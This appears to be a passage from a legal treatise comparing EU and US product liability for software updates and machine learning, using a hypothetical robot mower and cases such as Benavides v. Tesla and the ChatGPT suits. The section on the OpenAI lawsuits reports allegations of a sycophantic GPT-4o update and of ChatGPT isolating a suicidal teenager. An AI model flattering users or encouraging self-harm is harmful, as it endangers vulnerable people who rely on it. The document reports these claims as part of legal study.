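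Control probably ends when the maker can no longer update the product, for instance because the hardware is too old to run any new version. The result is less clear if the maker deliberately gives up the ability to update it. On a literal reading of the definition, control depends only on whether that ability exists, so a maker that shut down its servers would lose control and regain the later-defect defense for dangers that arise afterwards. A court may be reluctant to reward a shutdown that left thousands of machines without fixes, but the definition gives it no basis for treating the maker as still in control.

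Makers can fairly object to being liable for so long, but two provisions limit the burden. The ten-year limit bars most claims, even if the maker still controls the product. Article 7(3) also extends the older rule that a better product does not by itself make an earlier one defective, so that it now covers updates. If a maker improves obstacle detection in its 2033 mowers, that alone does not make its 2027 mowers defective.

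### No duty to update, but liability for a missing update

According to Recital 51, the Directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates or upgrades for a product". But under Article 11(2)(c), a maker loses the later-defect defense if the defect results from a lack of updates needed to maintain safety.

Wagner calls the sentence in the recital "a mystery" because he reads the article as implying a duty to provide updates. He accepts that an owner cannot use the Directive to force a maker to provide one. An owner who wants the update itself has to rely on contract law, such as the EU's rules on digital content.

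The recital is right about the legal remedy, since nobody can sue under the Directive to get a software patch. A maker that sends none breaches no duty under the Directive until the product is unsafe and hurts someone. Wagner is also right about the pressure on the maker, which has to pay for the injuries if it leaves a dangerous product alone. The duty to send security updates comes from other laws. The European Law Institute links Article 11(2)(c) to the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of connected products to supply such updates. That Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027, so they would not normally cover a mower sold on 1 March of that year.

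The exclusion applies if a necessary update was missing, whether or not the maker knew about the danger. A maker that could not have known about it has to rely on the development-risk defense instead.

It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers only security holes. Recital 51 mostly concerns cybersecurity, but the article refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety" without that restriction. The article's wording should prevail, because a camera that misreads a new kind of reflective playground surface can injure a child as badly as a hacker can, and the maker can fix both problems with an update.

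According to the recital, the liability should not apply if supplying or installing the update is beyond the manufacturer's control, for example because the owner does not install it. This could be harsh on the neighbor's child, who has no say in whether the mower's owner installs the update and might have to sue the owner instead. The child's family could argue that installation was within the manufacturer's control if the mower could have updated itself overnight or been prevented from starting until the owner installed the fix.

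### When a change makes a new product

Article 4(18) takes the meaning of "substantial modification" from product safety law. The Directive's own test applies only if safety law sets no threshold for the product. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares the definitions in three EU safety laws, which differ in what has to change and in whether it matters that the maker planned the change.

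| Law | When a change is substantial |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk |
| AI Act (high-risk systems) | The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose |
| Cyber Resilience Act | It affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or changes the intended purpose |
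| Revised Directive, if no safety law sets a threshold | It changes the original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it changes the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk |

Recital 39 in the Directive's preamble sets a looser test than the article, which prevails. The recital joins its criteria with "or", so a change in the risk profile alone would be enough, while the article requires both an unforeseen change and a change in the danger.

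A robot mower is a machine, so the test probably comes from the Machinery Regulation. Its full definition also requires that the change call for new guards or protective devices that affect the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. One mower can fall under several of these laws, and the Directive does not settle whether a change counts if it is substantial under one law but not another. The wording of Article 4(18)(a) arguably makes it enough for the change to be substantial under any one relevant safety law.

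When a manufacturer changes its own product, the words "foreseen or planned by the manufacturer" are better read as referring to what it had foreseen when it first sold the product. The AI Act and the Directive's own test both use that point in time. Every update is planned by the time a company sends it, so if that were enough, a manufacturer could never substantially modify its own product. Article 11(2)(d) and recital 39 are both based on the assumption that it can.

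The Commission's Blue Guide applies a similar test to software. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) summarizes it, an update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it also changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. The paper points out that this test suits separate patches, but an AI agent may change continuously.

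The AI Act deals with continuous change by letting the maker of a high-risk system set limits in advance. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that learning or periodic retraining within limits the maker has already assessed is not a substantial modification, but an update that affects compliance in unplanned ways can be one. If the mower's maker had specified in 2027 how far the stopping threshold could move, and learning had then moved it further, the family would have a better argument that the mower had become a new product.

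### The ten-year limit

Under Article 17, a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period when someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Nobody supplies the mower again when it downloads an update, so recital 40 treats the modification itself as the new supply.

In Case A, claims expire on 1 March 2037 if the update of 10 May 2028 is an ordinary one, and on 10 May 2038 if it is a substantial modification. A child injured in July 2037 can therefore claim only if the update is a substantial modification.

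Case A looks more like an ordinary update. Making a mower stop less often increases the risk, but the machine still does the same job, and the maker could make it safe again by restoring the old software rather than adding a guard. The family's best evidence against this view would be an original risk assessment that treated the old stopping threshold as fixed.

The classification doesn't affect the later-defect defense, which Article 11(2) removes for both ordinary software and substantial modifications. But Recital 58 describes substantially modified products as "essentially new products", which suggests that the new period covers the whole mower, including a blade guard that nobody has changed since 2027.

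Most families will have to sue much earlier. Article 16 sets a separate limit of three years from the day the injured person knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be held liable. A family that learned all of this in June 2028 would normally have to sue by June 2031, though national rules can pause the period.

The ten-year limit is hard to apply to a product that learns. Under Recital 40, a modification through learning dates from when it is "actually made", but a mower that becomes slightly less cautious after each of 300 overrides has no obvious date of modification. A series of small updates raises the same problem, and the Directive does not specify whether a court should add them together.

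Izquierdo Grau considers the fixed ten-year period unsuitable for products that keep learning, unless the learning amounts to a substantial modification and restarts the period. Before the revised Directive was adopted, the European Law Institute proposed that the limit should not apply to harm from machine learning unless the maker proved that the defect was already in the product when it was first supplied. To benefit from the limit, a maker would have had to prove the opposite of what it argues under the later-defect defense. Legislators did not adopt the proposal. Izquierdo Grau also sees a case for keeping ten years, since technology becomes outdated quickly and makers need a predictable period for insurance.

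### Who controlled the mower in Cases A to D

In Case A, the maker wrote and sent the update, so it controlled that change even if the owner pressed the button to install it. Article 11(2)(b) therefore removes the later-defect defense.

The maker also had control in Case B if it could send the mower updates, since it could have reset the learned values or limited how far they could change. It should then lose the later-defect defense. The maker will point out that the owner supplied the overrides, but the owner did not decide what the mower would learn from them. If the mower cannot receive updates, the family has to argue instead that the mower's ability to learn was defective from the start.

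In Case C, control matters only if the defect arose after 1 March 2027. If the flaw was in the mower on that date, the defect did not arise later, and the defense fails regardless of Article 11(2). If the mower became unsafe only when somebody invented a new kind of attack, the maker loses the defense because it could have sent a fix in 2029 and didn't. The defense would hold only if the danger was new and the maker could no longer supply an update by 2029.

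In Case D the maker may still control the mower, because it can send updates, but it did not consent to the retraining. Article 11(2) removes the defense "provided that it is within the manufacturer's control", and "it" could refer to the product or to the modification. If "it" means the product, the maker would be liable for every change a stranger made to a connected machine, and Article 8(2), which treats outside modifiers as manufacturers, would hardly ever apply to connected products. Recital 39 supports the narrower reading, that "it" means the modification, since it removes the defense for substantial modifications that the original manufacturer carries out or that are within its control.

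The maker can therefore raise the later-defect defense in Case D, at least against a claim based on the retraining. Its defense would be weaker if it had sold the garden-service company a retraining tool, because that looks like consent. The family could also argue that the maker knew businesses were retraining its mowers dangerously and should have sent an update to prevent it. That argument fails if the retraining replaced the software and cut the mower's connection to the maker, because the maker could no longer send an update.

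## Judging what the maker did after the sale: the US rule

American law has no equivalent of manufacturer's control. Courts still start from the product as it was on the day of sale, so a family complaining about a later update needs another basis for its claim. It can argue that the maker failed to warn owners, mishandled a recall, or made the update carelessly, or that the update was a new product with its own day of sale. How well these arguments work depends on the state.

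### The product on the day of sale

The day-of-sale rule is in section 2 of the Third Restatement. A separate chapter covers later warnings and recalls, and a claim under it can succeed whether or not the product was defective when sold. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* describes that chapter too narrowly, as dealing with defects that did not exist at the time of sale.

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much a plaintiff can win without relying on anything the maker did later. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent to look for his dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

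Benavides's family and Angulo claimed that the car's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. They said the car should have blocked Autopilot on roads like that one, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share came to more than $42 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

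Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) argues that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also objects that the jury heard Elon Musk's predictions about future self-driving cars, which drew attention away from what was possible at the time. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, a group of business associations filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) in support of Tesla. The brief relies on a Florida statute under which courts judge a design by the knowledge available "at the time of manufacture, not at the time of loss or injury." The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending that summer, and a decision before 2027 would be unusually quick.

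The plaintiffs' theory did not depend on an update, so the verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat one. The Florida statute could matter more in an update case. If a company builds a mower in 2027 and rewrites its software in 2028, its lawyers will argue that the time of manufacture was 2027, while the injured person will argue that the company manufactured the dangerous part in 2028.

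### The duty to warn after the sale

Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. Four conditions must all be met:

- The product is seriously dangerous, and the seller is aware of this or ought to be.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
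- The warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the Restatement, knew that manufacturers feared this duty. They called it "timeless" and a "monster duty" (Law Journal Newsletters, 2003), and wrote the four conditions partly to limit it. Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) gives the usual practical objection, that products often change hands, which makes their owners hard to trace. Supporters of the duty reply that manufacturers receive the reports of new dangers, so they are in the best position to pass them on.

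The practical objection is much weaker for a connected product. A mower company with an account for every owner can put a warning in its app within an hour, or on the mower's screen to reach someone who bought the mower secondhand. The parties will then rarely dispute the middle two conditions. They will argue about how serious the risk was and when the company should have known about it, and the company will find it harder to claim ignorance if the product sends it usage data.

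Not every state accepts section 10, and some go further than it does.

| State | Duty to warn after the sale |
|---|---|
| Iowa | Follows section 10 |
| New Jersey | Covers dangers the maker discovers, or reasonably should discover, after the product leaves its control |
| Minnesota | Only in special circumstances |
| Pennsylvania | Only if the product was already defective when sold |
| Illinois | None for dangers first discovered after the product left the maker's control |
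| Texas | Generally none, unless the maker took on the duty or kept significant control |

The Pennsylvania rule comes from a case about something similar to a missing update. Frick sold a refrigeration system in 1964. The plaintiff argued that the system became defective between 1985 and 1993, when Frick failed to tell the owner that extra parts known as snubbers were now recommended. The plaintiff asked the state's Superior Court to adopt section 10, which would have made it irrelevant whether the system was defective in 1964. The court declined to do so in a 1999 opinion by Judge Lally-Green.

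Iowa's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. A farmer had been hurt by a folding cultivator, and the trial judge told the jury to ask only whether the manufacturer had acted reasonably. According to LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*, the jury must also consider the specific factors in section 10, because a manufacturer faces burdens after a sale that it does not face before one.

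The Minnesota Supreme Court held in *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018) that the maker of a motor inside a ventilator had no duty to warn the ventilator's users of a fire hazard after the sale. A company that supplies an AI model for another company's robot could make a similar argument if it has no contact with the robot's owners. The argument would be less convincing if the supplier could change the model remotely.

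New Jersey's duty is broader. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* quotes the state's Supreme Court as holding that what a maker learns after the sale, or should have learned, can require it to take reasonable steps to notify buyers. Some states have not settled whether the duty exists. Before one trial, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire had to order briefs on whether New Hampshire would recognize it.

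The Texas exception may be the most useful for AI products. In *Bell Helicopter v. Bradshaw* (1979), a Texas appeals court upheld liability where the manufacturer had taken on the job of getting old rotor blades replaced but had not finished it. Later Texas courts have treated continuing control over the product as a reason to impose a duty after sale. They developed that idea for companies that controlled the servicing of their machines, but a company that can rewrite a mower's software overnight has more control. A Texas court could therefore reach something close to the EU rule without a new statute if it were willing to treat the ability to send updates as control.

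### Recalls and repairs

Section 11 of the Restatement makes it much harder to hold a maker liable for not removing a danger than for not warning about it. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government agency ordered the recall under a statute or regulation, or the seller volunteered to carry one out, and in either case the seller then failed to act with reasonable care. The drafters thought agencies were better placed than juries to decide when a recall is worth its cost.

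California is more demanding. Its standard jury instructions allow a claim that a manufacturer was negligent in failing to recall or retrofit a product once it knew, or should have known, of the danger. (To retrofit is to add a safety feature to a product already in use.)

Section 11 reflects how expensive it is to recall a million lawnmowers. Sending them a software fix costs far less. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US because of concerns about Autopilot's checks on driver attention, and the remedy was an over-the-air update. The argument for leaving the recall decision to an agency is much weaker when a fix is that cheap, but section 11 makes no exception for software. A company that starts sending a fix is treated as having volunteered, and is liable if it does so carelessly.

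### Carelessness in making an update

If the maker causes the danger by sending a bad update, ordinary negligence law covers the update, even if it came a year after the sale. The injured person doesn't need to rely on any special duty to warn or recall.

The largest dispute of this kind concerns CrowdStrike, a security company. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty configuration file that made its software read memory it should not have touched. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at more than $500 million and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October. Delta said CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the file on a single computer, and that the file arrived even though Delta had switched off automatic updates.

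In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass, along with part of a fraud claim. Her ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been careless, and it is unclear how far the case has moved since. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a separate suit that passengers had brought against CrowdStrike over their canceled flights, because the federal airline deregulation statute overrides state claims connected with airline services.

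Delta's claim is harder to win than the mower family's would be. Its losses were financial, and its contract with CrowdStrike limited what it could recover. Delta therefore alleged *gross* negligence, a more serious kind of carelessness that such limits often do not cover. A neighbor's child has a physical injury and signed no contract, so proving ordinary carelessness would be enough.

The evidence in a negligence case would be about testing. A plaintiff would look for facts like those in OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which had no launch test for sycophancy and was released despite expert testers' doubts. A jury might find that careless, or it might accept the defense that nobody in the industry was running such tests in April 2025. Few companies publish an account like OpenAI's, so most plaintiffs would have to obtain the test records through the court.

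*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general principles made by judges can already govern AI without new statutes. Bad updates support this argument fairly well, since a court can ask whether the maker took reasonable care without deciding what the product was or when it was sold. Missing updates are a harder test for it, because the result can differ from state to state.

### The update as a new product

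A plaintiff who wants strict liability can argue that each update is itself a product, distributed on the day the maker sends it. The Restatement covers companies that sell "or otherwise distribute" products, and a free download is arguably a distribution. The relevant dates in Case A would then be 1 March 2027 for the mower and 10 May 2028 for the new software. The maker will answer that nobody bought the update, that it was useless without the mower, and that standalone software may not be a product. The plaintiff's reading seems better than the maker's for a complete new version, but less natural for a small change to one setting.

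Aviation law offers a partial precedent. A 1994 federal statute bars most claims against makers of small aircraft after 18 years, but the period starts again for a new part that allegedly caused the accident. In *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter* (2000), a federal appeals court treated a helicopter's flight manual as a part, so revising it could restart the period, but only if the changed passage allegedly caused the crash. A judge could apply the same test to software by asking whether the update altered the behavior that hurt someone. The analogy is limited because the aviation statute expressly mentions new parts and most state product liability laws don't.

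The suits against OpenAI largely avoid the argument by treating a version as the product. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23. They allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. Lawyers for that family and other plaintiffs asked for their cases to be handled together partly because they involved the same product "and even version". Their petition, which accompanies the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the features they consider defective, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms and heightened sycophancy. If GPT-4o is the product, it doesn't matter that ChatGPT came out in 2022, and the plaintiffs can point to the earlier version as evidence that a safer one was possible.

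The best-known of these cases is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT had cut him off from his family and become his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The sycophantic update of late April cannot have contributed to his death, because OpenAI released it after he died. Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew the update less than three weeks after his death, and it had been live for only a few days. His parents blame earlier changes, alleging in their amended complaint that OpenAI loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025.

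OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it.

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco court joined *Raine* with eleven other suits, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. Four of the suits also allege that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against aiding suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A proven breach of a safety statute can replace other proof of carelessness. In October the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits that they expected to join the group. The rulings so far concern case management and give little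 indication of whether a change of model can make a chatbot defective.

### When a later fix cannot be used as evidence

Suppose the mower in Case A injures the child on 20 June 2028, and the maker restores the old stopping distance on 1 July. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents the family from using the fix to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, even though it looks like an admission. The rule exists because companies might put off repairs if every repair could be used against them.

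The rule covers only measures taken after the injury, so the family can still show the jury the version that ran on the mower before 10 May. That version is better evidence than the July fix because it proves that the maker had a safer design and replaced it. The family can also mention the fix if the maker denies that a safer version was feasible or that it controlled the software. For example, a maker that claims it could not have changed the mower risks letting the family prove that it did so eleven days later.

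State courts have their own rules, and California's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version does not apply to strict liability claims. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer will not leave a product dangerous, and invite more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair from a jury. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Oddly, a jury in the San Francisco state court might hear about them on a strict liability claim, while a federal jury generally would not. The difference matters in practice because a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause a related suit over two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

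### Medical devices approved by the federal government

Makers of some medical devices have a defense, called preemption, that the mower company lacks. A federal statute forbids states to set device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the Supreme Court treats an award of damages as such a requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The Court held that the device's premarket approval, the most demanding review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), blocked the patient's state-law claims.

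Most AI-enabled devices reached the market without that review, through a lighter process in which the FDA clears a device because it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which concerned a pacemaker, the Supreme Court held that this kind of clearance does not generally block state claims.

FDA approval does not completely protect a device's maker from lawsuits, because a patient can still sue under a state rule that matches a federal requirement. For example, a maker that changes the software of an approved insulin pump without the required FDA permission has broken federal law, and the patient may have a claim. If the FDA approved the new version, courts have generally extended that protection to it.

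The disputes concern changes that fall between these two situations, and fixes that the maker never issued. In *McMullen v. Medtronic* (2005), a man with a brain implant was injured during a heat treatment and said that Medtronic should have warned patients of the danger sooner. Federal rules allowed the company to add a warning before the FDA approved it but did not require it to. A federal appeals court in Chicago held that state law could not require it either. A device maker could make the same argument about a safety patch that it was allowed but not required to send. Other courts have let patients sue on other grounds. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the federal appeals court for the western states allowed a claim that the company had failed to report known problems to the FDA, because federal law already required those reports.

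The law is also unsettled when the FDA approves a plan for future software changes. The maker will argue that the approval covers every change made under the plan, while the patient will argue that the FDA approved a method and never saw the version that caused the injury. The patient's argument is stronger if the maker departed from the plan, for example by skipping a test.

### The lawnmower sold in the US

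Suppose the company had sold the same mower in Iowa on 1 March 2027. In Case A the family's best claim is negligence. That claim depends on whether the maker compared the new version's stopping distance with the old one's before 10 May 2028, and on the results. If the maker ran no such test, the family has a good case. If the maker tested carefully and the danger appeared only in unusual conditions, the family would want to claim strict liability, which requires persuading the court that the update was a new product. If complaints reached the maker before the accident, the family can add a claim for failure to warn.

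Case B fits the day-of-sale rule better than one might expect. As in Europe, the family can argue that the mower's ability to learn was a defect from the start, here because the design put no limit on what the owner's overrides could teach it. The maker's learning rule is separate from those overrides, so an expert could examine the rule without knowing why the owner pressed the button. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that adaptive AI entangles human and machine contributions too thoroughly for courts to trace harm to its source, which may be true of an AI agent that plans its own work but not of this mower. If the mowers send their learned settings back to the company, the family also has a claim for failure to warn from the point when the company should have recognized the danger in those settings.

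The outcome of Case C depends most on the state. If the maker could reasonably have foreseen the flaw in 2027, the design was defective at sale and the family can sue on that basis in any state. If not, the claim rests on what the maker did after the flaw came to light in 2029. In Iowa, section 10 would require a warning if the risk was substantial, and a company with an account for every owner could hardly argue that warning them was too great a burden. In Illinois the same claim would probably fail. In Pennsylvania the family would first have to prove that the mower was already defective in 2027, which it may be unable to do.

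A warning also protects a child next door less than it protects the owner. The family would have to prove that the owner would have read the message and stopped using the mower. The family would have preferred a patch. In California it could argue that a careful company would have sent one, but in a state that follows section 11 it would need a recall order. The mower company must tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, generally within 24 hours of learning of it, and the Commission can order a repair, a replacement or a refund. If the Commission had ordered a fix in 2029 and the company had carried it out carelessly, the family could sue over that carelessness.

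## Deciding whether the changed behavior is a defect

The mower in Case B learned from its owner's overrides to ignore small still objects, and then injured a child. The injury alone does not make the mower defective, so the family has to show that it was less safe than the law requires. European courts ask what safety the public is entitled to expect. Many American courts ask whether a different design would have been worth its cost, and some ask both questions. The two questions can lead to different answers for a mower that has changed since it was sold.

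### What the public is entitled to expect

Under Article 7(1) of the European Union's revised Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect (the consumer-expectation test) or less safe than EU or national law requires. The second ground makes the consumer-expectation test unnecessary where a safety rule applies. If a rule required robot mowers to stop at least 30 centimeters from any obstacle, a mower that had learned to stop at 10 centimeters would be defective regardless of what people expected.

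The word "entitled" means that the judge sets the standard. Recital 30 of the European Union directive refers to the public at large, not any particular person, so it does not matter that the owner had grown accustomed to how the mower behaved. The standard can be demanding. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case decided under the same test in the earlier 1985 Directive, patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no way to screen for it. The court still held the infected blood defective because the public had never accepted that risk.

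This test appeals to an injured person because it depends on what the product did. The child's family can argue that a mower should stop for a child, and they don't have to show how the mower could be redesigned. Peck argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that over-the-air updates and hidden capabilities call for a standard that tracks reasonable consumer expectations.

American critics have called the consumer expectations test vague, outdated and easy for juries to misuse. About half the states have eliminated or restricted it, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024). *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Nguyen, 2026) finds the Australian version badly suited to AI. People often have no settled idea of how safe a complex system should be, and marketing can inflate the expectations they do have. If a danger is well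 known, a court may also decide that the victim should have expected it, even if the maker could have removed it cheaply.

The complaint about vagueness is fair for a program that reads medical scans, since few patients could say how many missed tumors are acceptable. It hardly applies to the mower, because people can expect a garden machine to stop for a child without understanding machine learning.

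Nguyen's point about known dangers is more serious, because it might let a maker protect itself by publishing its product's weaknesses instead of fixing them. Nguyen cites research that found self-driving cars over five times as likely as human-driven ones to have accidents at dawn or dusk. A company that advertised this risk might argue that nobody was entitled to expect better. The revised Directive largely rules out that argument, since recital 31 provides that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

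### Whether the ability to learn raises expectations

Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider how any ability to keep learning after supply affects a product, but it does not specify whether that ability should make them stricter or more lenient. A maker could argue that everyone knows learning machines make mistakes, so the public should expect less of them. *AI-powered Medical Devices and the Development Risk Defense* (Parziale, 2025) considers this argument for a medical device that works well at first and then "learns to make mistakes", and concludes that legislators intended the opposite. Recital 32 describes a legitimate expectation that software and algorithms are designed to prevent hazardous behavior. If so, a company that sells a learning mower has to prevent it from learning hazardous behavior.

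A general warning would not help the maker much. Parziale compares a notice that a device may start giving wrong information to a leaflet that says "side effects may occur", and doubts that either could change what anyone is entitled to expect. A line in the mower's manual about adapting to the owner's habits would help even less against a claim by a child next door who has never seen the manual.

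Recital 32 says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The articles still require a defect, so this should not be read to cover every injury that follows from learning. Suppose a mower learns to start an hour earlier, and a visitor trips over it in full daylight. The learned behavior has caused harm, yet the mower may be as safe as anyone could expect. The more sensible reading is that the maker can't escape liability merely because it did not expect what the mower learned. Izquierdo Grau reads the recital similarly and adds that learning differs from unexpected behavior, because a product's training limits how far it can surprise its maker.

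### Better versions before and after the accident

Under Article 7(3), the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, even if the better product was already on the market. In Case A, the safer version came first, so the family cannot win just by showing that the mower stopped sooner before the update of 10 May 2028 than after it.

The claimant needs to show more than a change in behavior. They could show that the mower's new stopping distance is too short for a child, or that people had become entitled to expect the old distance. One neighbor's experience would be weak evidence of that entitlement, because the test concerns the public at large. A year in which 100,000 mowers all stopped at the same distance would be much better evidence. The maker might answer that the old version stopped so often that owners were switching the sensor off, so the update could have made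 the mowers safer overall.

Under Article 7(2)(g), courts also consider recalls and other safety interventions, including those by the company itself. A European judge could therefore take into account that the maker restored the old stopping distance on 1 July, a fact that Rule 407 would usually keep from an American federal jury. Under recital 35, however, supplying an update does not in itself show that the previous version was defective.

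### What a safer design would have cost

Courts apply the Third Restatement's definition of a design defect, in section 2(b), through the risk-utility test, which weighs the cost of a reasonable alternative design against the harm it would have prevented. FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* explains that consumer expectations are only one factor. The alternative does not have to be on sale anywhere. According to FindLaw's other account of the Restatement, an expert only has to testify that the maker could reasonably have adopted the alternative when the product was sold.

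In Case B the obvious alternative is to lock the stopping threshold so that learning cannot change it. Suppose this costs €6 per mower and the company sells 100,000 mowers, for a total of €600,000. Each injury causes a loss of €300,000, as in the child's case.

| Injuries the lock would prevent | Loss avoided | Cost of the lock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €300,000 | €600,000 | The design passes |
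| 2 | €600,000 | €600,000 | A tie, which the family loses because it has to prove the defect |
| 3 | €900,000 | €600,000 | Leaving out the lock is a defect |

At €300,000 per injury, the lock is worth its €600,000 cost if it prevents more than two injuries. The outcome of the case can depend on whether an expert predicts one injury or three among 100,000 machines, and few companies could measure so small a risk before launch.

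The other numbers can be disputed too. A locked mower will keep stopping at pine cones, and the maker will want to count that nuisance as a cost. If owners would pay €4 each to avoid it, the cost of the lock rises to €1 million, and the design passes even if the lock would prevent three injuries. The family can then propose a cheaper alternative. Suppose the mower could still learn, but a limit costing €2 per mower kept it sensitive enough to detect a child. The limit would cost €200,000 in total and be worth adding if it prevented a single injury. A good plaintiff's lawyer will look for the cheapest change that would have prevented the accident while preserving the mower's useful learning.

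In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski, the Restatement's drafters, defend the requirement of an alternative design. They argue that it is the majority rule in American case law and fits widely shared views of what liability is for. They say consumer expectations cannot work as a separate test of design, except where a product malfunctions. The best argument for their approach is that every mower trades some safety for usefulness, and the public's surprise at an accident is a poor guide to whether the maker made a bad trade. Buiten's *Product Liability for Defective AI* (2023) also proposes a risk-utility test for AI, and Nguyen thinks Australia should learn from it.

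Its weakness shows most clearly in the first row of the table. If the lock would have prevented only one injury, the injured child gets nothing, because protecting that child would have cost the company more than the injury did. The same mower may well fail the consumer-expectation test, because the public is entitled to expect that a mower will not lose the ability to stop for a child, and the €6 cost of preventing this is a weak justification.

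In practice, the two tests overlap. European judges have sometimes considered costs and alternatives when deciding what the public may expect. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did so in a 2009 case about airbags, as did the English High Court in *Wilkes v DePuy*, a 2016 case about a hip implant that broke. The casebook *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* finds that most American courts have also combined the tests, using risk-utility analysis to decide what protection consumers can fairly expect. In California a plaintiff can win under either test. If the plaintiff chooses risk-utility and shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Iowa follows the Restatement, so a family there would need the figures for a risk-utility analysis.

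Peck predicts that the requirement to prove an alternative design will not last long. That seems doubtful for updates, because the version the maker replaced is often an alternative with a record of real use. Proving an alternative is harder when the product learns. A locked threshold is simple to assess because it never moves, but if the family proposes a better way of learning, its expert has to work out what the mower would have learned in that garden from those overrides.

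### Comparing the mower with a person or another machine

Some scholars would compare an AI product with a human doing the same job. Izquierdo Grau reports a proposal by Atienza Navarro that courts ask whether a product's ability to learn makes an activity substantially less risky than if a person did it. This comparison gives judges a familiar reference point and would avoid punishing a company for selling an imperfect machine that is much safer than what it replaces.

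However, the comparison can be about whether a careful person would have avoided this particular accident or whether robot mowers cause fewer injuries overall than people with mowers do. A gardener pushing a mower would have seen the child, so the robot fails the first test, but it may easily pass the second. The results differ because machines make mistakes that people rarely make. Nguyen recounts a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

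Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that "safer than a human driver" is too crude a measure even for cars, because a fair human baseline is hard to construct and a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. That transfer could easily happen with mowers, since a person who pushes a mower risks their own feet, while a robot that works alone puts children and pets at risk. If 100,000 robots prevented ten injuries to owners and caused three to neighbors' children, the total would fall by seven. But the children would have borne a risk for somebody else's convenience, and it's hard to see why fewer injuries to owners should defeat the children's claims.

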